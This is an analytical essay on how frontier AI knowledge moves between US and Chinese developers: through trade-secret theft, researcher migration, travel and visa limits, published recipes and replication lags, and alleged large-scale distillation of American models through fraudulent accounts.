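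A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, although Chhabria called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

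Zhisuan has not become a known developer of frontier models. Files about Google's supercomputers are of limited use to a company without Google's chips and the engineers who run them, much as Fuchs's diagrams could not give the Soviet Union plutonium. The law also works slowly compared with AI development. More than three years passed between Ding's last uploads and his sentence, and xAI spent nine months on a suit against OpenAI and lost. Lawsuits may deter people from copying files, but judgments will usually come too late to protect a lead that lasts a few months.

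## Researchers moving between the United States and China

Unlike Ding, most researchers who move from the United States to China copy no files and break no law. They take only their training, experience and memory. Chinese companies are the closest foreign followers of the leading American ones, and many researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, so even a modest share of them returning could affect how long the American lead lasts. The effect depends on how many leave, what they know when they go, and how well Chinese developers would do with only researchers trained in China.

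### Where the researchers work

The longest-running count covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The think tank MacroPolo produced it for 2019 and 2022 and then closed. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China published a new edition, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, in September 2026. They used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 authors, about 40% of everyone with a paper at the 2025 conference. An author counts as Chinese-origin if they earned their undergraduate degree in China, whatever their nationality.

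| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors of Chinese origin | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |

An exodus probably didn't cause the fall in the American share. In 2022, 38% of the top researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Ma and Yang found that this share had risen by 4 percentage points by 2025. Chinese-origin researchers in America therefore made up roughly 17% of all authors in 2022 and 14% in 2025. The conference accepted about twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the number of these researchers almost certainly grew. China's share rose because the number of authors with Chinese degrees who worked in China grew much faster. The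 percentages in the table don't distinguish people who returned to China from people who never left.

Conference data are also a better guide to universities than to frontier companies. Akcigit and colleagues found that academics who move to industry publish far less, so the count probably misses many of the people who know the most valuable secrets. The conference has become less selective too, with 25,677 authors in 2025. The figures are accurate only to within a few percentage points. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, put the 2022 shares at 42% for American institutions and 28% for Chinese ones, whereas the new edition has 46% and 27%.

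### What "30 to 1" means

The new edition also reports that 30 Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States for every US-origin researcher who works in China, down from 46 in 2022. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes the US-origin group as having made "the opposite journey", which readers could easily take to mean Chinese researchers returning home.

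The ratio leaves out most returnees. Yang Zhilin, the founder of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. While he was a researcher there, he belonged to the 30. He now belongs to neither group, because he is a Chinese-origin researcher working in China. But a Chinese student who takes a first degree in California and then goes home counts as an American who moved to China.

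About 14% of the sample is some 1,450 people, so there must be about 50 US-origin researchers in China. The ratio would fall to 23 to 1 if 300 of the 1,450 returned to China, or if those 300 had never left. Some of the drop since 2022 could be due to chance, because the 2022 edition used a much smaller sample and probably included only a handful of such US-origin researchers.

Ma and Yang also report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Subtracting the number of researchers who took their first degree in each country from the number who work there gives almost the same figures. The gain and loss therefore seem to reflect moves over whole careers rather than a single year's migration.

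### How many go back

Measuring returns requires following the same people over time, which Sheehan and Zhuang did with the 2019 edition. Its sample of 675 authors included 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. That is a return rate of less than 2% a year. Because the sample is small, the true share who returned over the six years could plausibly be between about 5% and 18%.

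Of the 87 who stayed, 41 now work for American companies, more than half of them at seven large technology firms. Many had moved there from universities. So the researchers who took their American training into American industry outnumber the few who took it to China.

The rate at which Chinese researchers return from the United States may be rising. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that more than nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, compared with about 83% of more recent graduates. *The Great AI Return* (2026) cites an analysis by The Economist, which found that 12% of Chinese AI researchers with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China as of 2019, and a larger share by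 2025. The people Sheehan and Zhuang followed already had positions in America in 2019, and may have been less willing to leave than students who graduate now.

Even so, direct moves to China are probably a slow way for any one secret to leak. If 42% of a leading company's staff are of Chinese origin and 1.7% of them leave for China each year, about 0.7% of all staff make the move annually. If 50 people know a secret and 30% of leavers can re-create it, the waiting-time formula gives about nine years before someone takes it to China. The same calculation gave 7 to 11 months for a secret to leave OpenAI or DeepMind for another leading American company. If people went to China five times as often, the wait would still be nearly two years.

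This estimate has two weaknesses. Many of the people in the 2019 sample were at universities, and staff at OpenAI or Anthropic may get much better offers from China than they did. A secret can also spread to other American companies first, so that many more people know it. If four companies each had 50 such people, the nine years would shrink to a little over two.

### Programmes to bring scientists home

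China has been trying for two decades to raise the return rate. It launched the Thousand Talents programme in 2008 and a branch for younger scientists in 2011. Local governments, including Beijing's and Shanghai's, set up their own schemes. *China in Transition*, from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, describes appeals to cultural identity, social status and national development as well as money.

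The youth branch is the best studied. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang evaluated it in *Science* in 2023. The recruits had good publication records before moving, but as a group they fell short of the top tier. The most productive candidates were more likely to turn the offer down. After returning, the recruits published more than comparable scientists who had stayed abroad. The increase was mainly in papers that listed them as last author, a position usually held by the head of the team in laboratory sciences. The researchers could explain the increase by larger budgets and teams. China therefore gained productive laboratory heads, but much of the gain came from the funding and staff it gave them.

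*Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the American loss when researchers leave for China is less clear-cut than people tend to think.

Returnees can also improve the work of those around them. Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou (2026), whose working paper the Stanford brief summarises, tracked authors in elite chemistry, physics and life science journals. They defined returnees as scientists with Chinese names whose affiliation changed from a foreign institution to a Chinese one. The annual number of returnees rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half of the total of nearly 10,000 came from the United States.

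When scientists in China wrote a paper with a returnee for the first time, the quality of their work, judged by citations, rose by about 8% that year and by about 15% after three years. All of them had already worked with someone abroad, so the improvement was not just the usual benefit of a foreign co-author. But returnees presumably choose promising collaborators, which would explain some of the improvement.

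The paper also links one extra returnee at a typical institution to a 17% improvement among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee. A single arrival is unlikely to cause all of that. Institutions that are improving quickly attract returnees more easily, and it was easier for the researchers to adjust for an institution's existing strength than for its rate of improvement.

Returning chemists outperformed similar scientists who stayed in America, while returning life scientists fell behind those who stayed. AI was not among the fields studied. An AI laboratory may depend less on a professor's equipment and more on access to chips, which a returnee does not bring.

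After American investigators began treating Thousand Talents as a security concern, China stopped publicising it. Reuters reported in 2023 that a programme called Qiming had taken over much of its role, offering signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000) and recruiting in fields that included semiconductors. Qiming does not publish the names of its recruits, so outside researchers cannot evaluate it as Shi and colleagues evaluated Thousand Talents.

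The K visa, which China introduced in October 2025, lets young foreign graduates in science and technology come without a job offer. Chinese citizens don't need it, so it matters for returnees only if they have given up their citizenship. China had previously attracted very few foreign researchers. The Carnegie figures imply that more than nine in ten NeurIPS authors who work in China also took their first degree there. Those authors submitted their papers before the visa existed, so the figures can't show whether it works.

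### What a few returnees can do

Averages may hide the importance of a few people. The ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample had unusually prominent careers. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at some of China's best universities.

Yang Zhilin is the best known of these researchers. At Carnegie Mellon he was lead author on widely cited papers about language models, and in 2023 he founded Moonshot. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and in 2026 its Kimi models matched Meta's. Without Yang, Moonshot would probably not exist, though its engineers and investors might have gone to another Chinese company.

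However, Yang's career provides little evidence about leaking secrets, because he made his name with published research, which Chinese engineers could read wherever he lived. He brought the ability to judge which ideas were worth pursuing and a reputation that helped him raise money and hire.

Yao Shunyu is closer to the kind of leaver in the waiting-time formula. He was a researcher at OpenAI until 2025 and then became chief AI scientist at Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. Tencent's engineers, data and money could help it act on his advice more easily than a start-up could. If Buck's estimate of 2.5 months is about right, most of the specific secrets Yao knew when he left had lost their value well before the end of 2026. His sense of how a leading company chooses and runs its experiments should stay useful for longer.

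Most of the academics in press reports about a "reverse brain drain" have no apparent knowledge of how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (July 2026) profiled people who had moved that year, including a neurobiologist, a physicist who studies black holes and a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. Among the few who worked on AI were Ling Haibin, who created an early app for identifying plants, and Liang Jie, a computer vision researcher whose earlier work at Microsoft was used in video players and Blu-ray discs. These professors will still train students and may start new lines of research.

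In the steady-gap model, a researcher who comes straight from the leader raises d, the rate at which the follower learns from the leader. A professor mostly raises h, the progress the follower makes through its own work, and does so over years as students graduate. The professor's effect could be larger in the long run, but it would hardly show in a lag measured over a few months.

### Who built DeepSeek's models

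The main evidence for the view that China no longer needs many returnees is the career histories of DeepSeek's researchers. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a free database of publications, to look up the researchers who wrote the company's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201 people. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year.

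In June 2026 the same researchers published an update that added DeepSeek's next two papers (Hoover Institution, 2026). The number of authors with known affiliations rose to 271. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers in China, and 80 had an American affiliation.

DeepSeek's core team looks more international than its authors as a whole. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten had spent their whole careers in China. Authors with American ties also had more citations than the rest, with an average of 4,108 each. This could mean that the minority of authors with foreign experience did a disproportionate share of the important work.

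But the data on foreign experience are poor. The American institutions in the 2025 study include Pfizer, a cancer hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and a charity for infants and toddlers, which are unlikely places to find future language-model engineers. The study also lists Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among researchers who went back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and built his career in China. The database probably merged people with the same name, a common problem with Chinese names written in Latin letters. For example, two AI researchers called Yao Shunyu changed jobs in the same year, one moving from OpenAI to Tencent and the other from Anthropic to Google DeepMind.

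Such mistakes add foreign affiliations to people who never left, so the true share of home-trained authors may be well above 55%. They also inflate the citation averages if the database gives a junior engineer a senior professor's record. In the 2025 study, authors with American ties averaged more than 2,000 citations, but their median was 565, so a few records account for most of the difference. The database also undercounts foreign experience, because it misses anyone who studied or worked abroad without publishing.

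Not all the authors build models. The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model lists 30 people who labelled data and 17 who worked on business and compliance, alongside about 150 researchers and engineers. Data labellers and compliance staff probably have less reason than researchers to study abroad, so including them may raise the home-trained share of authors.

Zegart and Johnston also conclude that the United States struggles to keep the people it trains, because most of the DeepSeek authors with American experience ended up in China. Their sample can't support that conclusion. Most people who write DeepSeek's papers work for DeepSeek, which is in China, so most of them would be in China even if almost every Chinese student in America stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by starting with people in the United States.

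The study's main point is still convincing. Even with a generous allowance for errors, much of the team that built some of the best open-weight models had never worked or studied abroad, and neither had its founder. A Chinese developer therefore does not need a returnee in charge to become a close follower.

Migration can also affect researchers who train in China. Professors who have returned from abroad teach many of the country's AI students, and American companies have run research laboratories there for decades. Guo Daya, a core author of DeepSeek's R1 model, did his doctorate in a joint programme between Sun Yat-sen University and Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, so he could learn from an American company and then join a Chinese one without leaving China.

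Even if researchers stopped returning tomorrow, this accumulated training would remain. For a lead of several months, the returnees who matter most are those who come directly from a leading developer, and the evidence so far suggests they are rare. Over ten years, the larger number who become teachers and founders could matter more.

### American visa limits and investigations

The United States controls who enters more than who leaves. Since 2020 it has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions it believes support China's military. In 2025 the Trump administration began revoking the visas of some Chinese students with links to the Chinese government. That September it imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main work permit for skilled foreigners.

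Such limits reduce the number of people who could later take American knowledge home, but they also keep out many researchers who would have stayed. Of the 100 researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed, 87 stayed in the United States and ten returned to China. Excluding all 100 would have prevented those ten returns, but American universities and companies would have lost the work of the 87, many of whom would presumably have worked in China instead. In KrASIA's article, Sheehan estimates that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and finds it very hard to imagine that anything taken from the country could match that contribution. Nobody has measured the knowledge lost and the research gained in the same units, but the numbers of researchers staying and returning would have to be very different for exclusion to help.

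People who would see a leading company's most valuable secrets could be an exception. One leak of those secrets might harm the company more than the work of many ordinary researchers would help it. Visa rules are a blunt way to prevent such a leak, because they apply years before anyone knows who will have access to those secrets.

The $100,000 H-1B fee should affect the leading companies least. A developer that offers researchers millions of dollars can pay it, while a university or small start-up often can't. The fee also does not apply to most students who change to a work visa without leaving the country. It probably does little to push out people already at frontier companies, but it makes the United States less attractive to those deciding where to go.

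Ma and Yang think more Chinese graduates now stay in China partly because of tighter visa rules and partly because of the growing number of AI jobs there, but they do not separate the two effects. In its summary of Zegart and Johnston's study, the Hoover Institution warns that limits on Chinese students may speed up China's own training of researchers. That seems plausible, since Chinese universities and companies can recruit the graduates who can't go abroad.

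Investigations, by contrast, affect people who are already in the country and have relevant knowledge. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated suspected technology theft and undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of the prominent cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the American government. Researchers also described customs officers confiscating and searching their electronic devices.

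Prosecutions may deter some people from copying files, but they do not stop anyone from going home with what they remember, and suspicion gives people a reason to go. The United States made a similar mistake with Qian Xuesen in the 1950s. Sheehan and Zhuang cite studies across many disciplines that show a sharp rise in departures for China during these years. The effect seems to have been smaller in AI, since 87 of their 100 researchers stayed through the whole period. High pay and the chance to work at the best companies may have outweighed the pressure to leave.

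Chinese employers are trying to use the tension to recruit researchers. ByteDance, Ant Group, Kuaishou and others had recruiting booths at NeurIPS in San Diego in 2025. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance told Nikkei Asia that it was possible to work at the frontier in China too, which would have been much harder to say ten years ago. American pressure leads more researchers to return to China when good jobs are available there.

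### Chinese travel limits

China has begun to restrict foreign travel by AI staff at private companies. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before travelling abroad. China had long placed such limits on officials and staff of state companies. There were signs in early 2025 that the limits were reaching private AI firms, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were telling AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had had to hand in their passports. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reported that it remained unclear which employees the 2026 approval requirement covered.

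One trigger was Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the deal, and it kept Manus's co-founders from leaving China. An acquisition can move a whole team and its knowledge at once, so blocking one may protect more knowledge than stopping several people from leaving individually.

The government then put broader powers into law. Rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 let it stop citizens from leaving if they break export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). Citizens who return after committing crimes abroad that harm national security or interests can be barred from leaving for six months to three years. Officials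 quoted in Chinese state media say the rules are meant to standardise border management, and Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) rejects the view that they are a general tightening.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). An executive whose family cannot travel freely is much less likely to take a job in California.

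These limits should slow the movement of knowledge from China to the United States. That currently has relatively little effect on the gap between the two countries, because American developers are ahead and have less to learn. But the limits do help Chinese companies keep their researchers, and losing them to American developers would make China's lag longer.

The limits also make it harder for Chinese researchers to learn from the frontier. Engineers who can't attend conferences or visit friends in San Francisco miss the gossip that Buck describes and the personal contact of the kind that spread the TEA laser. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, expects elite researchers and founders to keep moving while students and mid-career engineers move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. But China's approval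 rules apply to the elite, so even the best-connected people on the Chinese side may now travel less.

The rules make returning to China riskier for researchers in America. A researcher who joins DeepSeek may not be able to go back to America if the job disappoints, or even to visit colleagues there. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious researchers in China may also feel they have to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. Some will leave before they become important enough to need permission. Ma told the Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

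The counts can't be used to measure the effects of the 2026 rules because the Carnegie data end with papers from 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang published their results in December 2025, about five months before Bloomberg reported the approval requirement. If the limits discourage researchers from returning, the effect should appear first among those with good alternatives abroad, including the few who know a leading American developer's current methods.

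## How long major models took to reproduce, and from what sources

A follower that can't hire people who know the leader's current methods has to learn from other sources. OpenAI published much of the recipe for GPT-3, withheld the methods behind GPT-4, and gave only hints about its reasoning model o1. The time rivals took to reproduce each model gives some idea of how much each kind of disclosure helps.

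The usual measure of reproduction time is the replication lag, the time from a model's announcement to another developer's model of equal capability. It can mislead because the leader may have had the model for months before announcing it, and the follower may have spent much of that time on something else.

### GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Its paper described the model's structure and training data, but OpenAI kept the weights and training software private. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's report for Rethink Priorities, examines GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, although it published nothing about Gopher for another year. Google's language-model team took about 18 months. Meta was the first developer to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed,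 releasing OPT-175B in May 2022, after 23 months.

| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Computing cost including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |

Meta's project took about eleven weeks, and publication came four months after training ended, so most of the 23 months passed before the project began. A recruit from OpenAI could have shortened the engineering by a few weeks at most, but might have persuaded Meta to start a year sooner.

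Counting OPT-175B as GPT-3's equal was also generous. It scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, which just met Cottier's threshold for equal performance, and Cottier later added that OPT-175B was very likely much weaker overall.

The cost fell mainly because Meta used newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Free software helped too. OpenAI had not released the programs that spread GPT-3's training over many chips, so researchers at Nvidia worked out their own methods and published them as Megatron-LM. Meta built on that code, and so did EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers that tried to copy GPT-3 on donated chips. EleutherAI's best model fell well short of GPT-3.

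Cottier ranks access to computing power as the main obstacle for developers in general and expertise as the second, though each can partly replace the other. Cottier estimates that four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have reproduced GPT-3 with $10 million for computing, because they could afford failed runs, but that with $2 million only the three to seven strongest laboratories could have.

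DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the engineers, but they weren't convinced that making language models much larger would be worthwhile. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that the Gopher team began scaling up soon after his move, and that GPT-3 further motivated DeepMind. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both companies by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Cottier could not tell how much of the speedup came from the paper, the publicity or inside knowledge.

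Anthropic would be the best test of what people contribute, because several of GPT-3's creators founded it in 2021. A commenter discussing Cottier's study online guessed that the company had matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, within about six months of starting. The firmest public evidence is a December 2021 paper in which Anthropic experimented on its own models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest was less than a third of GPT-3's size, but Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3 if it trained on more text. Anthropic had therefore probably come close to matching GPT-3 within its first year, though whether it took six months or eleven is unknown.

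Even if the guess is right, Anthropic matched GPT-3 about 13 months after the announcement, earlier than Meta. People who had done the work before could apparently bring a new company to that level quickly, but DeepMind, an established laboratory with its own chips and experienced staff, got there sooner without them.

### GPT-4

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave many test results but left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. The report did contain one useful hint, that OpenAI had predicted the model's final loss from much smaller training runs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said training cost more than $100 million.

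Google announced a comparable model, Gemini Ultra, after nine months, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus after twelve. Meta released the first open-weight model in the same class, Llama 3.1 405B, after 16 months, with a long paper on how it had trained the model.

Rivals therefore did not take obviously longer to catch up when the recipe was secret than when it was published. But this comparison may understate the effect of secrecy, because rivals were trying harder by 2023. ChatGPT had convinced large technology companies that language models were worth billions of dollars, which DeepMind and Google had not believed in 2020. With the same effort, rivals might have matched GPT-4 faster if they had known how OpenAI built it.

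OpenAI benefited more clearly from keeping GPT-4 itself secret. It finished training the model in August 2022. Counting from then, Google was about 16 months behind and Anthropic about 19. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI too early to bring the final recipe. People who moved later could have brought parts of it, but neither company has disclosed what it learned from them.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

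On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it trained the model with reinforcement learning and that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. It published a few samples of the reasoning and hid the rest from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released o1, and released the finished version, R1, on 20 January 2025, about four months after o1. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of American competition mathematics problems, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1.

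DeepSeek's paper explained the method in detail. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training strengthens the attempts that did better than the rest of their group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the model solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the correct attempts. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, this training raised the score on the same mathematics problems from 15.6% to 71.0% without any worked examples to imitate.

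R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on a few thousand worked examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning. The paper also described two approaches that had failed: scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps. Readers could skip those experiments, much as Soviet physicists skipped the gun-type plutonium bomb.

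DeepSeek put the cost of the final training of V3, the base model for R1, at about $5.6 million and the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000. These figures leave out staff, earlier research and failed experiments.

No researcher is publicly known to have moved from the o1 project to DeepSeek before R1. DeepSeek had published its group-comparison method in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI showed o1. DeepSeek seems to have needed evidence that reinforcement learning would work at this scale more than it needed details of OpenAI's method. On the day R1 came out, Moonshot published a similar method and comparable scores for its model Kimi k1.5. Two companies getting similar results at the same time suggests that published research and OpenAI's hints were enough for a capable team, though both companies may also have learned from the outputs of other companies' models.

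The four-month gap also understates OpenAI's lead. If OpenAI had kept o1 secret for ten months before releasing it, as Buck reports, R1 came about 14 months after the company first had a working model.

### What publication gives rivals

A full recipe spares followers the search for a method and many of the failed attempts. DeepSeek published one for reasoning models in its R1 paper and released the weights under a licence that lets anyone train on the outputs. Within days, a small group at the University of California, Berkeley reported reproducing the basic effect in a tiny model on a simple number game for about $30. The model was far from the frontier, but the experiment let people without much money study the method. In 2022, Meta had similarly published the logbook of OPT-175B's training, which recorded dozens of manual restarts.

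Hints such as OpenAI's charts for o1 narrow the possible methods but don't reveal the full one, so they help most the teams already working on the problem. Knowing only that something is possible mainly changes how much a company is willing to spend. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on how performance grows with scale, another developer would have needed about six months to make the same discoveries, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

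American laboratories began delaying papers before they began withholding methods. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for about nine. In 2022, Cottier thought the three leading developers would probably become more closed. A few months later, OpenAI published the GPT-4 report without describing its training method, and DeepMind later began delaying sensitive papers by six months. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 but did not fully explain how it had trained them.

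Chinese developers have stayed more open. In July 2026, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on its Kimi blog and promised to release the weights by 27 July, along with a technical report. It also named the two changes to the model's structure it considered most important. A follower has less to lose by publishing than a leader does, and open weights attract users who might otherwise choose an American service.

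This openness limits what American secrecy can achieve. Once one capable follower works out and publishes a method, every other developer can read it, including the leader's domestic rivals. o1's method stayed proprietary for about four months after OpenAI announced the model, until DeepSeek and Moonshot published their own methods.

Alibaba releases many open-weight models but has withheld the weights of some of its strongest, including Qwen3-Max in 2025. Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines carried out the first stage of training its Inkling model independently, but started fine-tuning it on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. American companies forbid rivals to use GPT or Claude in this way, so an American start-up may find it easier to learn legally from a Chinese model than from an American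 one.

### How distillation works

Distillation is the main alternative to researcher mobility as an explanation of how followers catch up. The original technique, from 2015, trains a student model to match all the probabilities a teacher model assigns. If the teacher gives three possible next words 70%, 20% and 10%, the student learns all three figures. Companies other than the teacher's owner usually see only the text it produces. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore describes today's distillation as a kind of synthetic data, which is training text written by a model.

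Besides supplying answers, a teacher model can grade the student's answers or write new problems for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes rivals using its model Claude to do both.

DeepSeek's R1 paper compares two ways of training an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0% on the competition problems after reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% after fine-tuning on R1's answers. For a small model, learning from a strong reasoner's answers worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. But the fine-tuned model still scored below R1's 79.8%, and the method depends on already having a stronger model.

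### What American companies alleged in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers.

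| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and of saving the answers. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

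Anthropic bases these claims on account data, such as internet addresses and details that matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. Outsiders can't check most of this data, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But OpenAI has made separate complaints, so large-scale collection very likely took place. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much the collected answers improved the Chinese models. Zhipu, for example, used most of its 3 million exchanges to clean up material it already had.

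The boldest claim came from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, which in a joint advisory in September called distillation the "critical core" of six companies' model development. The advisory gives no measurement to support this. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions. OpenAI's o1 is not on the list. The list for Moonshot includes a gpt-oss model, which OpenAI released under a licence that lets anyone build on it.

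### How the accused replied

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier accusation in 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A developer can therefore train on some of a rival's outputs without opening an account with that rival.

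The sharpest dispute was over Kimi K3. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes his reply, along with researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

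Xian's argument rules out Fable as the source of K3's basic abilities, because nobody pretrains a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in two weeks, but it leaves open a last round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The argument also doesn't cover older models. In its September account of Moonshot's activity, Anthropic mentions Opus, a model family available well before K3, but not Fable.

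Another Moonshot executive, Huang Zhenxin, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited the company's own changes to the model's structure and training, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of the release, accepted that distillation could not explain K3's performance. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the American advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures. The ministry also described distillation as a common practice that American companies use too, which does not deny that the Chinese companies did it.

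A rough calculation helps reconcile the two sides. If each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges held 5,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or part of one), they would total 115 billion tokens. That is about 0.6% of the 20 trillion tokens of training data that Huang mentioned, so Moonshot must have obtained nearly all of K3's pretraining data elsewhere. But 115 billion tokens would be an enormous fine-tuning set, and a model learns much of how to reason and use tools during fine-tuning.

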